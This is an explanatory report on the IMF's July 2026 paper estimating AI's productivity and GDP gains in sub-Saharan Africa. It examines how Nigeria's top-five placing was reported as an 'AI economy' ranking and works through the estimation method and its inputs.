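# The IMF's July 2026 assessment of Nigeria as an African AI economy

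## What did the IMF publish in July 2026, and how did Nigeria respond?

On 21 July 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors its member countries' economies and lends to governments in financial difficulty, published a study by its own economists of what artificial intelligence (AI) could add to the economies of sub-Saharan Africa. Nigeria, Africa's most populous country, is one of the five countries in the region for which the economists estimate the largest gains. Within a day a Nigerian newspaper had presented this as a ranking of "AI economies", and by the end of the month Nigeria's communications minister, Bosun Tijani, had welcomed the study as support for the government's plans.

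Sub-Saharan Africa here means the countries that the IMF's African Department covers. That excludes Egypt, Morocco and the rest of North Africa, so the list of five doesn't show how Nigeria compares with them.

### The paper and its standing

*Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026) examines how much AI could raise output in the region over ten years and what the obstacles are. Martin Schindler and Andrew Tiffin led a team of eight, under the general guidance of Andrea Richter Hume. Schindler is a mission chief in the IMF's African Department, an official who leads the IMF's talks with a member government.

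*Unlocking the Potential* is number 13 in the IMF's 2026 series of departmental papers, which present staff research on questions that concern a whole region or several countries. The paper carries a notice that its views are those of its authors and do not necessarily represent those of the IMF, its management or its Executive Board. The usual press wording, "the IMF ranks" or "the Fund warned", therefore somewhat overstates the paper's authority. Still, it is more than a private opinion, because colleagues in several other IMF departments commented on it and the IMF published it under its own name.

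The IMF also discussed AI in its 2026 Article IV consultation with Nigeria, part of its regular formal review of each member's economy. According to allAfrica's *Nigeria's AI Opportunity Hinges On Power, Broadband, Skills* (2026), the IMF named cyberattacks, technical failures and the misuse of AI as risks in that review.

### What the figures measure

The paper refers throughout to gross domestic product (GDP) and productivity. GDP is the value of all the goods and services a country produces in a year. Productivity, which economists measure as total factor productivity, is how much a country produces from a given amount of labour and capital (things like machines, buildings and software).

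If an accounting firm in Lagos prepares 100 sets of accounts a month, and the same staff with the same equipment start to prepare 102, the firm's productivity has risen by 2 per cent. If it then buys more computers and reaches 104, the extra two sets add to its output but not to its productivity, because they come from added capital. The paper's GDP figures are larger than its productivity figures because Schindler and colleagues assume that where AI makes firms more productive, firms will also invest more.

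They mainly contrast two scenarios. If AI use, infrastructure and the mix of industries stay as they are, AI adds a total of 0.2 per cent to the region's productivity and 0.4 per cent to its GDP over the whole decade. This report calls this the current-conditions estimate. In the high-adoption scenario, where AI spreads faster, reaches more sectors and raises farm productivity, the gains are about 2.1 per cent for productivity and 4 per cent for GDP. The obstacles to these larger gains are unreliable electricity, patchy and expensive internet access, a shortage of skills and computing power, thin investment and weak regulation. Schindler called the lower figure "a rounding error" in an interview for Reuters' *AI could lift Sub-Saharan Africa economy 4% if power, internet improve* (2026).

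Schindler and colleagues also express the 4 per cent as nearly half a percentage point of extra growth a year, and here it is easy to slip. A percentage point is the plain difference between two percentages. Suppose an economy would grow by 4 per cent a year without AI. An extra 0.4 of a percentage point makes that 4.4 per cent. A rise of 0.4 *per cent* in the growth rate would make it 4.016 per cent, which nobody would notice. After ten years at 4.4 per cent the economy is about 4 per cent larger than it would have been at 4 per cent, so the yearly figure and the ten-year figure describe the same gain. (The paper itself is a little loose on this: its charts label productivity gains in percentage points where the text mostly has per cent. The quantity is the same.)

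The other measure to know is the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, which scores how ready a country is to use AI. It is the average of four parts:

- digital infrastructure
- human capital, meaning skills and education, together with labour-market policies
- innovation and economic integration
- regulation and ethics

The score runs from 0 to 1, and sub-Saharan Africa has the lowest average of any region. Schindler and colleagues advise using the index to diagnose where a government needs to invest, not to rank countries. Preparedness is separate from the estimated gain, which depends heavily on the kinds of work people do. A country with many office jobs can therefore have a relatively large estimated gain and still be poorly prepared. The index is also distinct from two non-IMF indexes that Nigerian officials often cite, the Government AI Readiness Index of the British consultancy Oxford Insights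 and the Global Index on Responsible AI.

### From "largest gains" to "top 5 AI economies"

The first reports were about the region. Reuters led with the 4 per cent figure and the conditions attached to it on the day of publication. Nairametrics (2026), a Nigerian business news site, also led with the figure that day and did not present the paper as a ranking.

The ranking appeared on the afternoon of 22 July, when the Abuja newspaper Leadership published Aro-Lambo's *IMF Ranks Nigeria Among Top 5 AI Economies* (2026). The article is much more careful than its headline. Its opening sentence describes Nigeria as one of the five sub-Saharan economies with the highest *potential productivity gains* from AI, along with South Africa, Mauritius, Botswana and Namibia. Aro-Lambo later quotes a warning from the IMF publication that the estimates reflect present conditions and are not a forecast. The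 headline omits the region, the word "potential" and the fact that the list is about gains. A reader who saw only the headline would think that the IMF had measured the size or strength of national AI industries.

Even the article overstates the finding at one point. Aro-Lambo writes that the finding underscores Nigeria's "growing capacity" to use new technologies, but then attributes the country's place to its employment structure, meaning a larger share of people working in finance, information technology and professional services. A country can have many bank workers without its capacity to use AI having grown.

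The IMF paper may have been described as a ranking partly because Leadership's readers had just seen an actual one. On 10 July the newspaper reported that Nigeria came first in Africa, and 38th in the world, on the Global Index on Responsible AI, after a statement from the communications ministry. Coverage of the IMF had been less positive in June 2024, when Nairametrics (2024) reported the IMF's view that Nigeria, among other developing countries, lacked the digital infrastructure for AI. The new paper does not retract that view, and much of it is about the same shortage across the region.

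By 31 July the claim had become broader again. The technology news site iAfrica published Whitehead's *Tijani Welcomes IMF's Naming of Nigeria as a Leading African AI Economy* (2026). Its title used "African" instead of "sub-Saharan", so the comparison seemed to include Egypt and Morocco, which the paper's list of five does not cover.

### The minister's response

Tijani heads the Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy, which is responsible for telecommunications and the government's AI policy. President Bola Tinubu appointed him in 2023. RefinedNG's *Nigeria's Bosun Tijani Named Among TIME100 AI Leaders* reports that he was on Time magazine's 2025 list, and that he said Nigeria might lack the computing power and infrastructure but did have the talent.

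In Whitehead's report, Tijani calls the IMF's "recognition" an encouraging signal of Nigeria's readiness. Esene's *Nigeria's AI Moment* (2026), published later the same day on the Nigerian site YNaija, gives a fuller version of the response. It quotes Tijani as saying that the IMF's analysis "strongly validates the direction of our Strategic Blueprint", the ministry's plan for the digital economy. He adds that knowledge, policy, digital infrastructure, innovation and access to capital are inputs to growth in every sector and should not be seen as isolated technology projects.

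The YNaija byline gives only Isime Esene's name, but Odoh (2026), in *Nigeria Ranks Africa's First On Global AI Ranking Index*, identifies Esene as a media aide in Tijani's office who issued the ministry's statement on the responsible-AI index earlier in July. The YNaija article therefore gives the ministry's view and is the closest thing to an official statement on the IMF paper. It is a good source for what Tijani said, but a poor one for judging whether he was right.

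Esene argues that the conditions in the IMF paper match the blueprint's five pillars: knowledge; policy; infrastructure; innovation, entrepreneurship and capital; and trade. Schindler and colleagues do call for investment in skills, infrastructure, local innovation, regional integration and regulation. But they address those priorities to a whole region, and one would expect any digital-economy plan to include skills and infrastructure. Such general agreement supports the choice of pillars but is not evidence that the programmes under them work.

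Esene also makes one passage sound more favourable to Nigeria than it is in the original. Schindler and colleagues observe that South Africa, Nigeria and Kenya hold nearly half of the region's data centres, which house the computers that run AI and other online services. Esene presents this as the IMF describing Nigeria as an exception in a region short of computing capacity. In the paper, the sentence is part of a passage on how limited and unevenly spread that capacity is, and both Reuters and Nairametrics reported the figure as a warning about widening inequality between countries.

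### The six initiatives

Whitehead's headline credits Tijani with a "six-initiative build-out". Esene's article has the names:

- The National AI Strategy is the government's overall framework for developing and using AI responsibly.
- The National AI Trust is an institution meant to bring government, industry and universities together around investment in AI and its adoption.
- The Nigeria AI Scaling Hub aims to take AI tools that have worked in trials into wide use in health, education and agriculture.
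- The AI Collective is a network of researchers, start-ups, companies, officials and civil-society groups.
- N-ATLAS, short for Nigerian Atlas for Languages & AI at Scale, is an open-source language model (an AI system that reads and writes text) for Nigerian languages.
- ATLAS Umoja is a plan to extend N-ATLAS to languages across Africa.

Whitehead and Esene probably mean the same six, since the number agrees and their articles appeared within hours of each other. Other sources support most of the list. Earlier in 2026, TechAfrica News (2026) reported that Tijani was looking to the AI Collective, the AI Trust and N-ATLAS to turn readiness into results. The strategy appears in the July statement from the Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation & Digital Economy, *Nigeria Ranks First in Africa on Latest Global AI Ranking Index*. Esene is the source for including the Scaling Hub and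 ATLAS Umoja in the six.

ATLAS Umoja was also brand new. Esene says it was launched at an African Telecommunications Union conference in Abuja, and YNaija's *Dr. Tijani Calls for Deeper Cooperation Among Member States* (2026) reports that the two-day meeting ended on Friday 24 July. The IMF paper had come out that Tuesday, before the conference began, so the launch could not have affected the paper's estimates.

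The list leaves out the ministry's 3 Million Technical Talent programme, which aims to train three million Nigerians in digital and technical skills, although Esene says that the IMF paper refers to it. It also omits the ministry's plan for a national fibre-optic network. Both are more relevant to the barriers the paper lists than a network of researchers is.

### After July

On 30 September, ten weeks after its report on the top five, Leadership published another article on the paper, with a different reporter and emphasis. The article, which allAfrica republished, opens with Nigeria's potential but quickly turns to the weak infrastructure, limited digital access and skills shortages that could hold it back. Aro-Lambo had mentioned these obstacles on the first day.

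Tijani was still minister on 3 November, when the newspaper Vanguard published Jeremiah's *FG laying solid AI foundation for businesses to thrive* (2026); "FG" is the federal government. At an Oxford Global Think Tank event, Tijani said that the state could lay foundations for AI but that businesses would have to build the growth on them. He named five foundations: connectivity, computing and data infrastructure, data, skills and research, and policy and institutions. He did not name electricity, which comes first among the barriers in the IMF paper and is the responsibility of another ministry.

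## Does the IMF paper call Nigeria a leading AI economy?

Schindler and colleagues never call Nigeria or any other country a "leading AI economy". They name Nigeria about twenty times, counting chart labels. Some of these mentions are flattering, a few are unflattering, and many have little to do with how good the country is at AI.

Part of the trouble is that "AI economy" could mean at least four things:

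- potential gain: how much AI could add to a country's output
- preparedness: whether the country has the infrastructure, skills and rules that AI needs
- present use: how many workers and firms already work with AI
- production: how much AI the country's own companies and researchers build

The top-five lists cover only potential gains. Schindler and colleagues give no figure for how many Nigerians use AI, and they don't try to measure AI production in any country. Their assessment of Nigeria's preparedness is less favorable.

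### The two top-five charts

South Africa is first in the productivity chart, followed by Mauritius, Nigeria, Botswana and Namibia. The order in the GDP chart is the same, except that Botswana is third and Nigeria is fourth. Both charts are labelled "baseline", meaning the estimate under current conditions.

Nigeria and Botswana swap third and fourth place between the two charts because of how each country's income divides between wages and capital, not because of how either country uses AI. To get from productivity to GDP, the economists allow for extra investment, and they allow for more of it where a larger share of national income goes to the owners of capital. In an invented example, AI raises productivity by 0.30 per cent in one country and 0.28 per cent in another. If capital takes 40 per cent of income in the first country and 50 per cent in the second, GDP rises by 0.50 per cent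 in the first and 0.56 per cent in the second, which reverses their order.

The gains are small. The economists give a number in the text only for South Africa, which tops the African list with a gain of about 0.4 per cent over ten years. Nigeria's gain is lower. The averages for Europe and the Western Hemisphere are about 1 per cent.

Mauritius, an island state of about 1.3 million people, is second on the list, and Namibia is also on it, but Kenya is not. Kenya is the home of the mobile payment service M-Pesa, and Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 have announced a billion-dollar data centre campus there. Schindler and colleagues describe both with approval. Leaving out Kenya while including Namibia would be very odd in a list of the region's leading AI economies, but it makes sense in a list of where AI's effect on productivity would be largest under present conditions, because that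 effect depends heavily on the kinds of jobs people do.

### What the mix of jobs measures

Schindler and colleagues write that six countries (Botswana, Mauritius, Namibia, Nigeria, the Seychelles and South Africa) have a job mix closer to that of emerging market economies than to the regional pattern. All but the Seychelles are in the top five, which suggests that the job mix largely determines which countries rank highest.

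Exposure, the measure used here, is how far the abilities a job needs overlap with what AI can do. About four-fifths of jobs in sub-Saharan Africa have little exposure, compared with about 45 per cent in Europe and the Western Hemisphere. A country with more accountants, bank staff and civil servants, and fewer farm labourers, has more exposure.

Some of what puts Nigeria in the top five may be unwelcome to the workers whose jobs are affected. Across the region, AI would probably assist the worker in just under 10 per cent of jobs, but there is a significant risk that it would replace the worker in about 13 per cent. The chart that places Nigeria near the emerging markets has one corner marked "largest benefit" and another marked "greatest disruption". A data-entry clerk in Lagos adds to Nigeria's exposure just as a judge does, although AI threatens the clerk's job far more. And if a firm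 gets the same work done with fewer clerks, its productivity rises.

Nigeria's job mix reflects how its economy developed over decades, and it would look much the same if the government had no AI strategy.

### Where Nigeria is missing

Schindler and colleagues come closest to praising governments in a passage about preparedness. They name Kenya, Mauritius, Rwanda, the Seychelles and South Africa, but not Nigeria, as countries where "targeted investment, institutional commitment, and proactive policy stances" have produced comparatively advanced technology sectors.

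The five countries are examples, and the paper has no country-by-country scores, so a country's absence from the list doesn't necessarily mean it has done badly. The economists add that even these five face "a steep climb" compared with Singapore. Still, a minister would want their country on this list because it is the one that gives credit for policy.

A footnote on data protection also contrasts Kenya, which has made "measurable progress" in enforcing its 2019 law, with Nigeria, where the 2023 law still faces basic problems of organisation and enforcement. This is weak evidence, because Kenya had a four-year head start and the footnote gives no source for the comparison. But the paper rarely compares Nigeria directly with another country, and regulation is one of the four parts of the AI Preparedness Index.

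### The early movers

The passage most favourable to Nigeria is in a discussion of winners and losers. Schindler and colleagues expect that, if governments do nothing, the near-term gains will go mainly to skilled workers and formal firms in fields such as finance and technology, and to "early-mover economies and urban hubs" with stronger electricity, internet connections and computing capacity, especially the areas where data centres cluster. They name South Africa, Nigeria and Kenya in brackets as the places they have in mind.

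This is about as close as they come to calling Nigeria a leader, and other details also support that description. Nigeria, Egypt, Kenya and South Africa together attracted about 84 per cent of Africa's venture capital in 2024. Nigeria is also one of five countries where the African technology company Cassava and the chipmaker Nvidia plan to install 12,000 of the specialised processors that AI runs on. Schindler and colleagues argue that such advantages tend to build on themselves, because investors prefer places that already have infrastructure and capital.

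There are three reasons for caution, though. First, the region's data centres now mainly serve telecommunications companies and ordinary cloud computing, so they are a useful start for an AI industry but do not amount to one. Second, Nigeria does poorly on electricity. In the World Bank surveys that the economists cite, 86 per cent of Nigerian firms own or share a generator, compared with 65 per cent in Kenya and 63 per cent in South Africa. Third, the economists are warning in this passage that AI could widen inequality. They list small informal businesses without reliable power, rural communities and poor households among those who might lose out. Nigeria has a great many of all three, and data centres do little for rural communities without a signal.

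Putting the paper's lists next to each other shows how little they overlap:

| Country | Place for productivity gain | Place for GDP gain | Job mix like emerging markets | Named as comparatively well prepared | Named as a data centre hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mauritius | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nigeria | 3 | 4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Botswana | 4 | 3 | Yes | No | No |
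| Namibia | 5 | 5 | Yes | No | No |
| Seychelles | Not in top five | Not in top five | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kenya | Not in top five | Not in top five | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rwanda | Not in top five | Not in top five | No | Yes | No |

South Africa is the only country on all of them, so if the paper did contain a case for a regional leader, it would be for South Africa.

### Use of AI, and the six initiatives

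Schindler and colleagues give only examples of current AI use in Nigeria: chatbot tutoring in secondary schools, a Nigerian homework-help platform called uLesson, and health chatbots that people reach through WhatsApp. These show that Nigerians are using AI for practical things, but not that they use it more than their neighbours, and the paper has similar examples from Kenya, Ghana and Rwanda. The only adoption figure, which comes from Microsoft's data on Windows devices, is below 10 per cent and covers the whole region.

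None of the six initiatives that the ministry linked to the IMF's findings appears anywhere in the paper, including the notes and references. In the passage on African languages, the economists credit Masakhane, a community of more than 1,000 people in 30 countries who build open data and tools for those languages, but they don't mention N-ATLAS, Nigeria's own language model. In the passage on national AI strategies, they say that about a dozen countries in the region had drafted one by early 2026, without naming Nigeria's or any other country's.

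As Esene said in the ministry's response, the IMF paper does name the Three Million Technical Talent programme. It does so in one sentence, which gives the launch date and target but no results. That sentence is part of a discussion of skilled people leaving for richer countries, and is followed immediately by a caution that this loss will remain hard to stop without more computing capacity in Africa.

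The paper leaves out the six initiatives, so it isn't evidence that they work. The omission isn't a judgement on them, because a paper about a whole region can't cover every national programme, and ATLAS Umoja didn't yet exist.

### How gains became economies

The phrase "top five" in the headlines comes from a chart by Schindler and colleagues, "Top Five AI Productivity Gains in Sub-Saharan Africa", which ranks the countries. Leadership's headline kept "top five" and "AI" but replaced "productivity gains" with "economies", and iAfrica's later headline also dropped the number.

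Aro-Lambo's article under the Leadership headline changes the paper's claim more subtly, by reporting the IMF as explaining that Nigeria "stands out" for its job mix. The paper lists Nigeria alphabetically among six countries and does not single it out. Aro-Lambo also says the job mix is why Nigeria is in the top five. Schindler and colleagues don't quite say this, since they make the two points in different parts of the paper, but it is a fair inference from how their estimate works. The later Leadership article that allAfrica republished in September is closer to the paper. It names all six countries and says they have relatively greater exposure to AI.

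An accurate headline would have been "Nigeria among five African countries with most to gain from AI, IMF economists estimate." Adding "sub-Saharan" and "under present conditions" would have made it fully precise.

### Was the minister wrong?

Tijani had some grounds for calling the paper an encouraging signal of Nigeria's readiness and for saying that it validated the direction of the ministry's plans.

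Nigeria is in the top five on both charts, and the economists expect it to be one of three places that benefit early, along with Kenya and South Africa. They label only these three on their chart of how individual countries would fare with faster adoption. A minister trying to attract investors could reasonably call that encouraging. The paper's priorities also broadly match the ministry's, which lends some support to Tijani's plans.

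"Readiness" is the wrong word, however, and "opportunity" would have been right. Readiness means nearly the same as preparedness, and on preparedness the paper leaves Nigeria out of its good examples and has a data protection footnote that counts against it. "Validates" is also too strong. The top-five estimates assume that adoption and infrastructure stay as they are, so they exclude anything the ministry's programmes might achieve in future, and Nigeria's place on the list would be much the same if all six initiatives closed.

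### The IMF's regular review of Nigeria

The IMF published *Nigeria* (2026), its annual Article IV review of the country, six weeks before the AI paper. The review has more authority than the AI paper because the Executive Board discussed it on 1 June and issued its own assessment.

That assessment doesn't mention AI. The Board praised three years of economic reform and said Nigeria most needs to do more on governance, security, electricity, agriculture, infrastructure and human capital. Electricity, infrastructure and skills are also among the main barriers in the AI paper. The IMF's team held talks in Lagos and Abuja in March, and its report lists the ministers of finance, budget, agriculture and power among those it met. The report doesn't list the communications minister, Tijani, though he or his staff may have been among the "other senior government" officials.

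The review supports the idea that Nigeria's digital sector matters. The IMF lists information and communication among the industries that drove growth in 2025, along with agriculture, property, and oil and gas. When Nigeria's statisticians updated how they calculate GDP, the sector's share of the economy rose. But the AI paper's estimated gain for the region under current conditions is small, at 0.4 per cent over a decade. Nigeria's economy would grow that much in about five weeks at the 4.1 per cent rate the IMF projects for 2026. It also puts the poverty rate at 63 per cent in 2025, and Schindler and colleagues fear that AI will leave poor people behind.

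The warning about AI misuse that allAfrica reported from the review probably comes from the risk matrix in the annex. The section on the economic outlook has only one related line, that cyberattacks could undermine financial stability. Either way, the warning concerns the financial system, not how advanced Nigeria is in AI.

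## How does the IMF estimate what Nigeria gains from AI under present conditions?

For each sector, the IMF economists multiply the share of work that AI could affect by the share of workers or firms that already use AI and by the saving AI brings them. They then weight the results by sector size and add them up. For Nigeria, this gives a productivity gain of between 0.2 and 0.4 per cent over ten years.

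Acemoglu (2025) worked out this method for the United States in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, and Schindler and colleagues write that they closely follow both his approach and his numbers. They mainly add a sector-by-sector calculation, using a formula by Filippucci, Gal and Schief, three economists at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

### Sorting the jobs

The exposure scores come from a 2021 index by Felten, Raj and Seamans that compares the abilities each occupation needs with what AI can do. Schindler and colleagues classify occupations above the median score as high exposure and those below it as low exposure.

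They then divide the high-exposure jobs, again at the median, using a second score that Pizzinelli and others published in 2023. This score measures complementarity, or how far a job still needs a human. A judge's job scores high, for example, and a data-entry clerk's scores low.

| Group | Example | Share of jobs in sub-Saharan Africa | Share in Europe and the Western Hemisphere |
|---|---|---|---|
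| Low exposure | Farm labourer | 77.3% | 44 to 45% |
| High exposure, high complementarity | Judge | 9.8% | About 25% |
| High exposure, low complementarity | Data-entry clerk | 12.9% | 30 to 32% |

"High exposure" only means above the median for all occupations, so a job just above the median falls into the same group as one far above it.

The chart where Nigeria resembles the emerging markets has no figures for individual countries, so the paper doesn't give the percentage of Nigerian jobs in each group.

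### The productivity formula

The economists calculate the ten-year productivity gain like this:

productivity gain = the sum, over all sectors, of (sector weight × exposure × adoption × saving)

Exposure is the share of a sector's tasks that AI affects. Adoption is the share of workers or firms that use AI in their work, and saving is how much AI cuts the cost of a task.

A sector's weight, which economists call a Domar weight, is the value of everything the sector produces divided by the country's GDP. The weights add up to more than 1 because some output goes into other products. A mill's flour, for example, counts once as the mill's output and again as part of the bakery's bread. This double counting is deliberate, because a saving at the mill also makes bread cheaper. The reasoning rests on Hulten's theorem, under which a small cost saving in one sector raises the whole economy's productivity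 by the saving times the sector's weight. The theorem becomes less accurate as the savings get larger, but that hardly matters for a total as small as 0.2 per cent.

Complementarity does not appear in the formula, so it affects who gains from AI but not the total gain. The formula weights each sector by its output rather than its employment. Nigeria's GDP revision, which showed that the information and communication sector was a larger part of the economy, would therefore have raised an estimate of this kind by itself. Schindler and colleagues don't specify whether they used the revised figures.

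### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Two countries have the same three sectors, and 10 per cent of workers in every sector use AI. The saving in farming is a third of the saving elsewhere, roughly the ratio in the IMF paper. The weights add up to 100 per cent to keep the sums simple.

| Sector | Exposure | Adoption | Saving | Gain within the sector | Weight in country A | Weight in country B |
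|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 10% | 10% | 5% | 0.05% | 50% | 30% |
| Industry and trade | 20% | 10% | 15% | 0.30% | 40% | 40% |
| Office services | 60% | 10% | 15% | 0.90% | 10% | 30% |

The gain in farming is 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 0.05 per cent. For country A, the total is:

(0.50 × 0.05) + (0.40 × 0.30) + (0.10 × 0.90) = 0.235 per cent

For country B it is:

(0.30 × 0.05) + (0.40 × 0.30) + (0.30 × 0.90) = 0.405 per cent

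Country B gains far more because it has more office work, and a given amount of office output adds 18 times as much to the total as the same amount of farm output. Country B's workers use AI no more often than country A's and save no more when they do.

If the farm saving were 15 per cent, as in the other sectors, country A's total would rise only to 0.285 per cent, because so few farm tasks are exposed. Adoption matters much more, since doubling it everywhere would double both totals.

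The IMF paper is not quite consistent about farming. The economists write in one passage that savings in agriculture are about a third of those in other sectors, and in another that the estimate assumes no adoption in low-exposure sectors, in which case farming would add nothing. The choice hardly matters here either, because country A would still gain 0.21 per cent without farming.

### From productivity to GDP

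The GDP figure also includes the extra investment that the economists expect. The standard way to add it is:

GDP growth = productivity growth + (capital's share of income × growth of capital)

If capital grows at the same rate as GDP, the equation becomes the one in the IMF paper:

GDP gain ≈ productivity gain ÷ (1 − capital's share of income)

The region's published gains, 0.2 per cent for productivity and 0.4 per cent for GDP, fit a capital share of one half, since 0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. But both figures are so heavily rounded that they would fit any share from just under 30 per cent to two-thirds. The high-adoption scenario's figures of 2.1 and 4.0 per cent are more precise and imply a share of 46 to 49 per cent, so one half is about right.

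About half of the GDP gain therefore comes from extra investment, which the economists assume rather than estimate. In the same paper, they describe how hard it is to finance AI projects in much of the region. If Nigerian firms can't borrow at a reasonable cost, the extra investment may come late or not at all. The productivity figure is safer because it doesn't depend on this assumption.

Even *Africa Can Grow Faster With AI* (2026), an Inter Press Service article by Schindler, Tiffin and their co-author Nikola Spatafora, conflates the two figures. It gives the productivity figure of 0.2 per cent as the gain to the region's GDP.

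### The results, and Nigeria's share

The productivity gain averages 0.2 per cent across the region, ranging from almost nothing in several countries with few exposed jobs to 0.4 per cent in South Africa. Nigeria's bar on the productivity chart has no number, but the paper allows a rough estimate. Nigeria ranks third, so its gain must be smaller than South Africa's. It is also unlikely to be below 0.2 per cent, because the economists at one point describe that figure as the region's median. Elsewhere they call it a GDP-weighted average, but the two may well round to the same number here. If capital's share in Nigeria is also about a half, the GDP gain would be between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent.

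The regional figure is therefore slightly too low for Nigeria. A Nairametrics (2026) commentary by Henry Nduka Onyiah, a technology risk adviser, has the subheading "The low number is where Nigeria sits today", but that number, 0.2 per cent, describes the whole region. The correction makes little practical difference, because even 0.4 per cent over ten years is only 0.04 per cent a year.

The published gain is 0.2 per cent for Africa and about 1 per cent for the richer regions. Differences in exposure to AI and in its adoption explain nearly all of this gap. About 23 per cent of jobs in sub-Saharan Africa are exposed, compared with about 56 per cent in Europe and the Western Hemisphere, and adoption is a third to a half as high. Multiplying the exposure ratio, roughly two-fifths, by the adoption ratio implies that a gain of 1 per cent in Europe would correspond to a gain of about 0.13 to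 0.20 per cent in Africa.

The absolute level of the gain is harder to reproduce. The economists mention a commonly assumed saving of about 30 per cent. Multiplying that by 23 per cent exposure and 9 per cent adoption gives a productivity gain of 0.6 per cent, three times the published figure. The difference isn't necessarily a mistake, because a job that counts as exposed still includes many tasks that AI doesn't affect, and the saving may apply only to the labour cost of a task. Schindler and colleagues don't provide a table of the values they used for each sector, so readers can't recalculate Nigeria's gain from the paper alone.

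### How good are the inputs?

The exposure scores are old by the standards of AI. Felten and colleagues published their index in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, and updated it for language models in 2023. Since then, companies have built AI agents, which carry out long, multi-step tasks with little supervision. Jobs already counted as exposed, such as programming, are now far more so, and some below the median might now be above it. Schindler and colleagues acknowledge that the jobs affected will probably change quickly as AI improves. Taken alone, the age of the scores makes the estimate more likely to be too low than too high.

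It's less clear whether the next problem overstates or understates Nigeria's gains. Felten and colleagues scored occupations using descriptions of American jobs, and the IMF economists apply those scores everywhere, as if an accountant did the same work in Lagos as in Chicago. An accountant in Lagos may spend more of the day on paper receipts, cash and visits to government offices, and AI is little help with these. But Schindler and colleagues point out that African firms have automated less so far, so there may be more left to automate. They add that capital costs more in Africa, which works against automation.

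The Nigerian job data may be a bigger weakness, because Nigeria's high ranking depends on them. They come from the International Labour Organization (ILO), and the economists warn that the ILO's data offer little detail. The economists used the "latest available" figures for each country without giving the year for Nigeria, so its figures could be several years old.

Broad job categories could matter a lot in a country with so many small traders. A woman who sells phone credit from a roadside table and an agent who sells insurance from an office may both count as sales workers. If the whole category counts as exposed to AI, Nigeria's job mix will look more like an emerging market's than it is. The paper doesn't check for this, so I wouldn't rely much on Nigeria's exact place.

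The economists take AI adoption rates from Microsoft's Windows data. The rate is 9 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa, higher only than South Asia's 8 per cent, compared with 22 per cent in Europe and Central Asia and 30 per cent in North America.

Most Africans who go online do so by phone, and few phones run Windows. Microsoft adjusts its figures for Windows' market share and for how many people use phones instead of desktop computers, but the adjustment doesn't measure what people do on their phones. If someone in Kano asks a health chatbot a question on WhatsApp, no Windows device records it. Phone users in Nigeria may use AI more than the adjustment allows for, or less.

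Microsoft's figure also includes AI use outside work, whereas the formula requires use at work. A student who uses a chatbot for homework adds to Microsoft's figure but not to any firm's productivity. Counting such use would make the estimate too high, while missing phone use would make it too low. The estimated gain is proportional to the adoption rate, so if the true rate were 18 per cent instead of 9, the gain would be twice as large.

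The paper doesn't make clear whether the formula uses a separate adoption rate for Nigeria or a regional one. If all countries share one rate, Nigeria's place in the region doesn't depend on how much Nigerians use AI.

### Why other economists get ten times as much

Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise productivity in the United States by about 0.7 per cent over ten years. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula and got 6.8 per cent.

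Their version of the formula covers the whole economy at once and has four inputs. It replaces adoption with the share of exposed tasks where AI would be worth paying for. It also multiplies by labour's share of costs, because the saving applies only to labour.

| Estimate | Tasks exposed to AI | Exposed tasks where AI is worth paying for | Labour saving | Labour's share of costs | Productivity gain over ten years |
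|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 57% | 0.7% |
| Aghion and Bunel, main estimate | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% |
| Aghion and Bunel, highest | 68% | 80% | 40% | 57% | 12.4% |

(Schindler and colleagues describe Aghion and Bunel's estimate in a footnote as "up to" 6 per cent. In fact that is close to their main estimate, and their highest is twice as large.)

The biggest difference is in exposure. Acemoglu's 19.9 per cent comes from a study of whether a language model could greatly reduce the time each task takes. Aghion and Bunel use 60 per cent, from Pizzinelli and others, who scored whole occupations by the abilities they require. Acemoglu's choice seems better to me. If AI can help with a third of a lawyer's tasks, the formula should count a third of the job, but the Pizzinelli measure counts all of it.

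This matters for Nigeria because Schindler and colleagues sort jobs with the Pizzinelli measure but say they closely follow Acemoglu's numbers. They don't explain how they get from that measure to his numbers. If they reduced the exposure figures to match his, that would explain part of the gap between 0.6 and 0.2 per cent.

Aghion and Bunel have the better case on the share of tasks where AI is worth paying for. The 23 per cent figure comes from a study of computer vision (software that interprets images) in American firms at the prices of the time. Using it for a ten-year estimate means assuming that AI won't get cheaper. Aghion and Bunel assume that computing costs fall by 22 per cent a year, which makes AI worthwhile for about half of the exposed tasks within ten years. That reasoning applies only partly to Nigeria, because cheaper AI does little for a firm that has no reliable electricity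 or internet connection.

The disagreement about savings is smaller. Acemoglu averaged two studies, one of customer-service staff and one of professionals doing writing tasks, and got 27 per cent. Aghion and Bunel added a third, in which AI raised programmers' productivity by 55.8 per cent, and got 40 per cent. Acemoglu had left that study out because its task was so narrow. Schindler and colleagues cite "newer" studies with gains of almost 60 per cent for programmers as a sign that the usual 30 per cent may be outdated. They may mean the study that Aghion and Bunel added, which dates from 2023. If Aghion and Bunel's 40 per cent replaced Acemoglu's 27 per cent and nothing else changed, Nigeria's gain would be about 0.3 to 0.6 per cent.

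The result can be much higher with more recent estimates of the productivity boost from AI. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) includes a version of the calculation that keeps the 19.9 per cent of tasks and 57 per cent labour share but uses a boost of 175.1 per cent, which the researchers project from experiments with newer models. Multiplying the three figures gives a gain of about 20 per cent over ten years.

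I don't think that figure is right. It leaves out the share of tasks where AI is worth paying for, so it assumes that firms will use AI wherever they can. It also treats a rise in productivity as a saving of the same size. A worker whose productivity rises by 175 per cent does a task in about 36 per cent of the time, which is a saving of 64 per cent, and no saving can exceed 100 per cent. Correcting both errors, with Acemoglu's 23 per cent for the missing share, lowers the gain to about 1.7 per cent, which is still more than twice Acemoglu's own estimate.

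In *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, Abdelrahman and Foerster (2026) find that two well-known measures of American productivity don't yet provide strong evidence of a lasting rise. They add that the signals were similarly mixed at the start of the 1990s productivity boom.

### Two other IMF estimates

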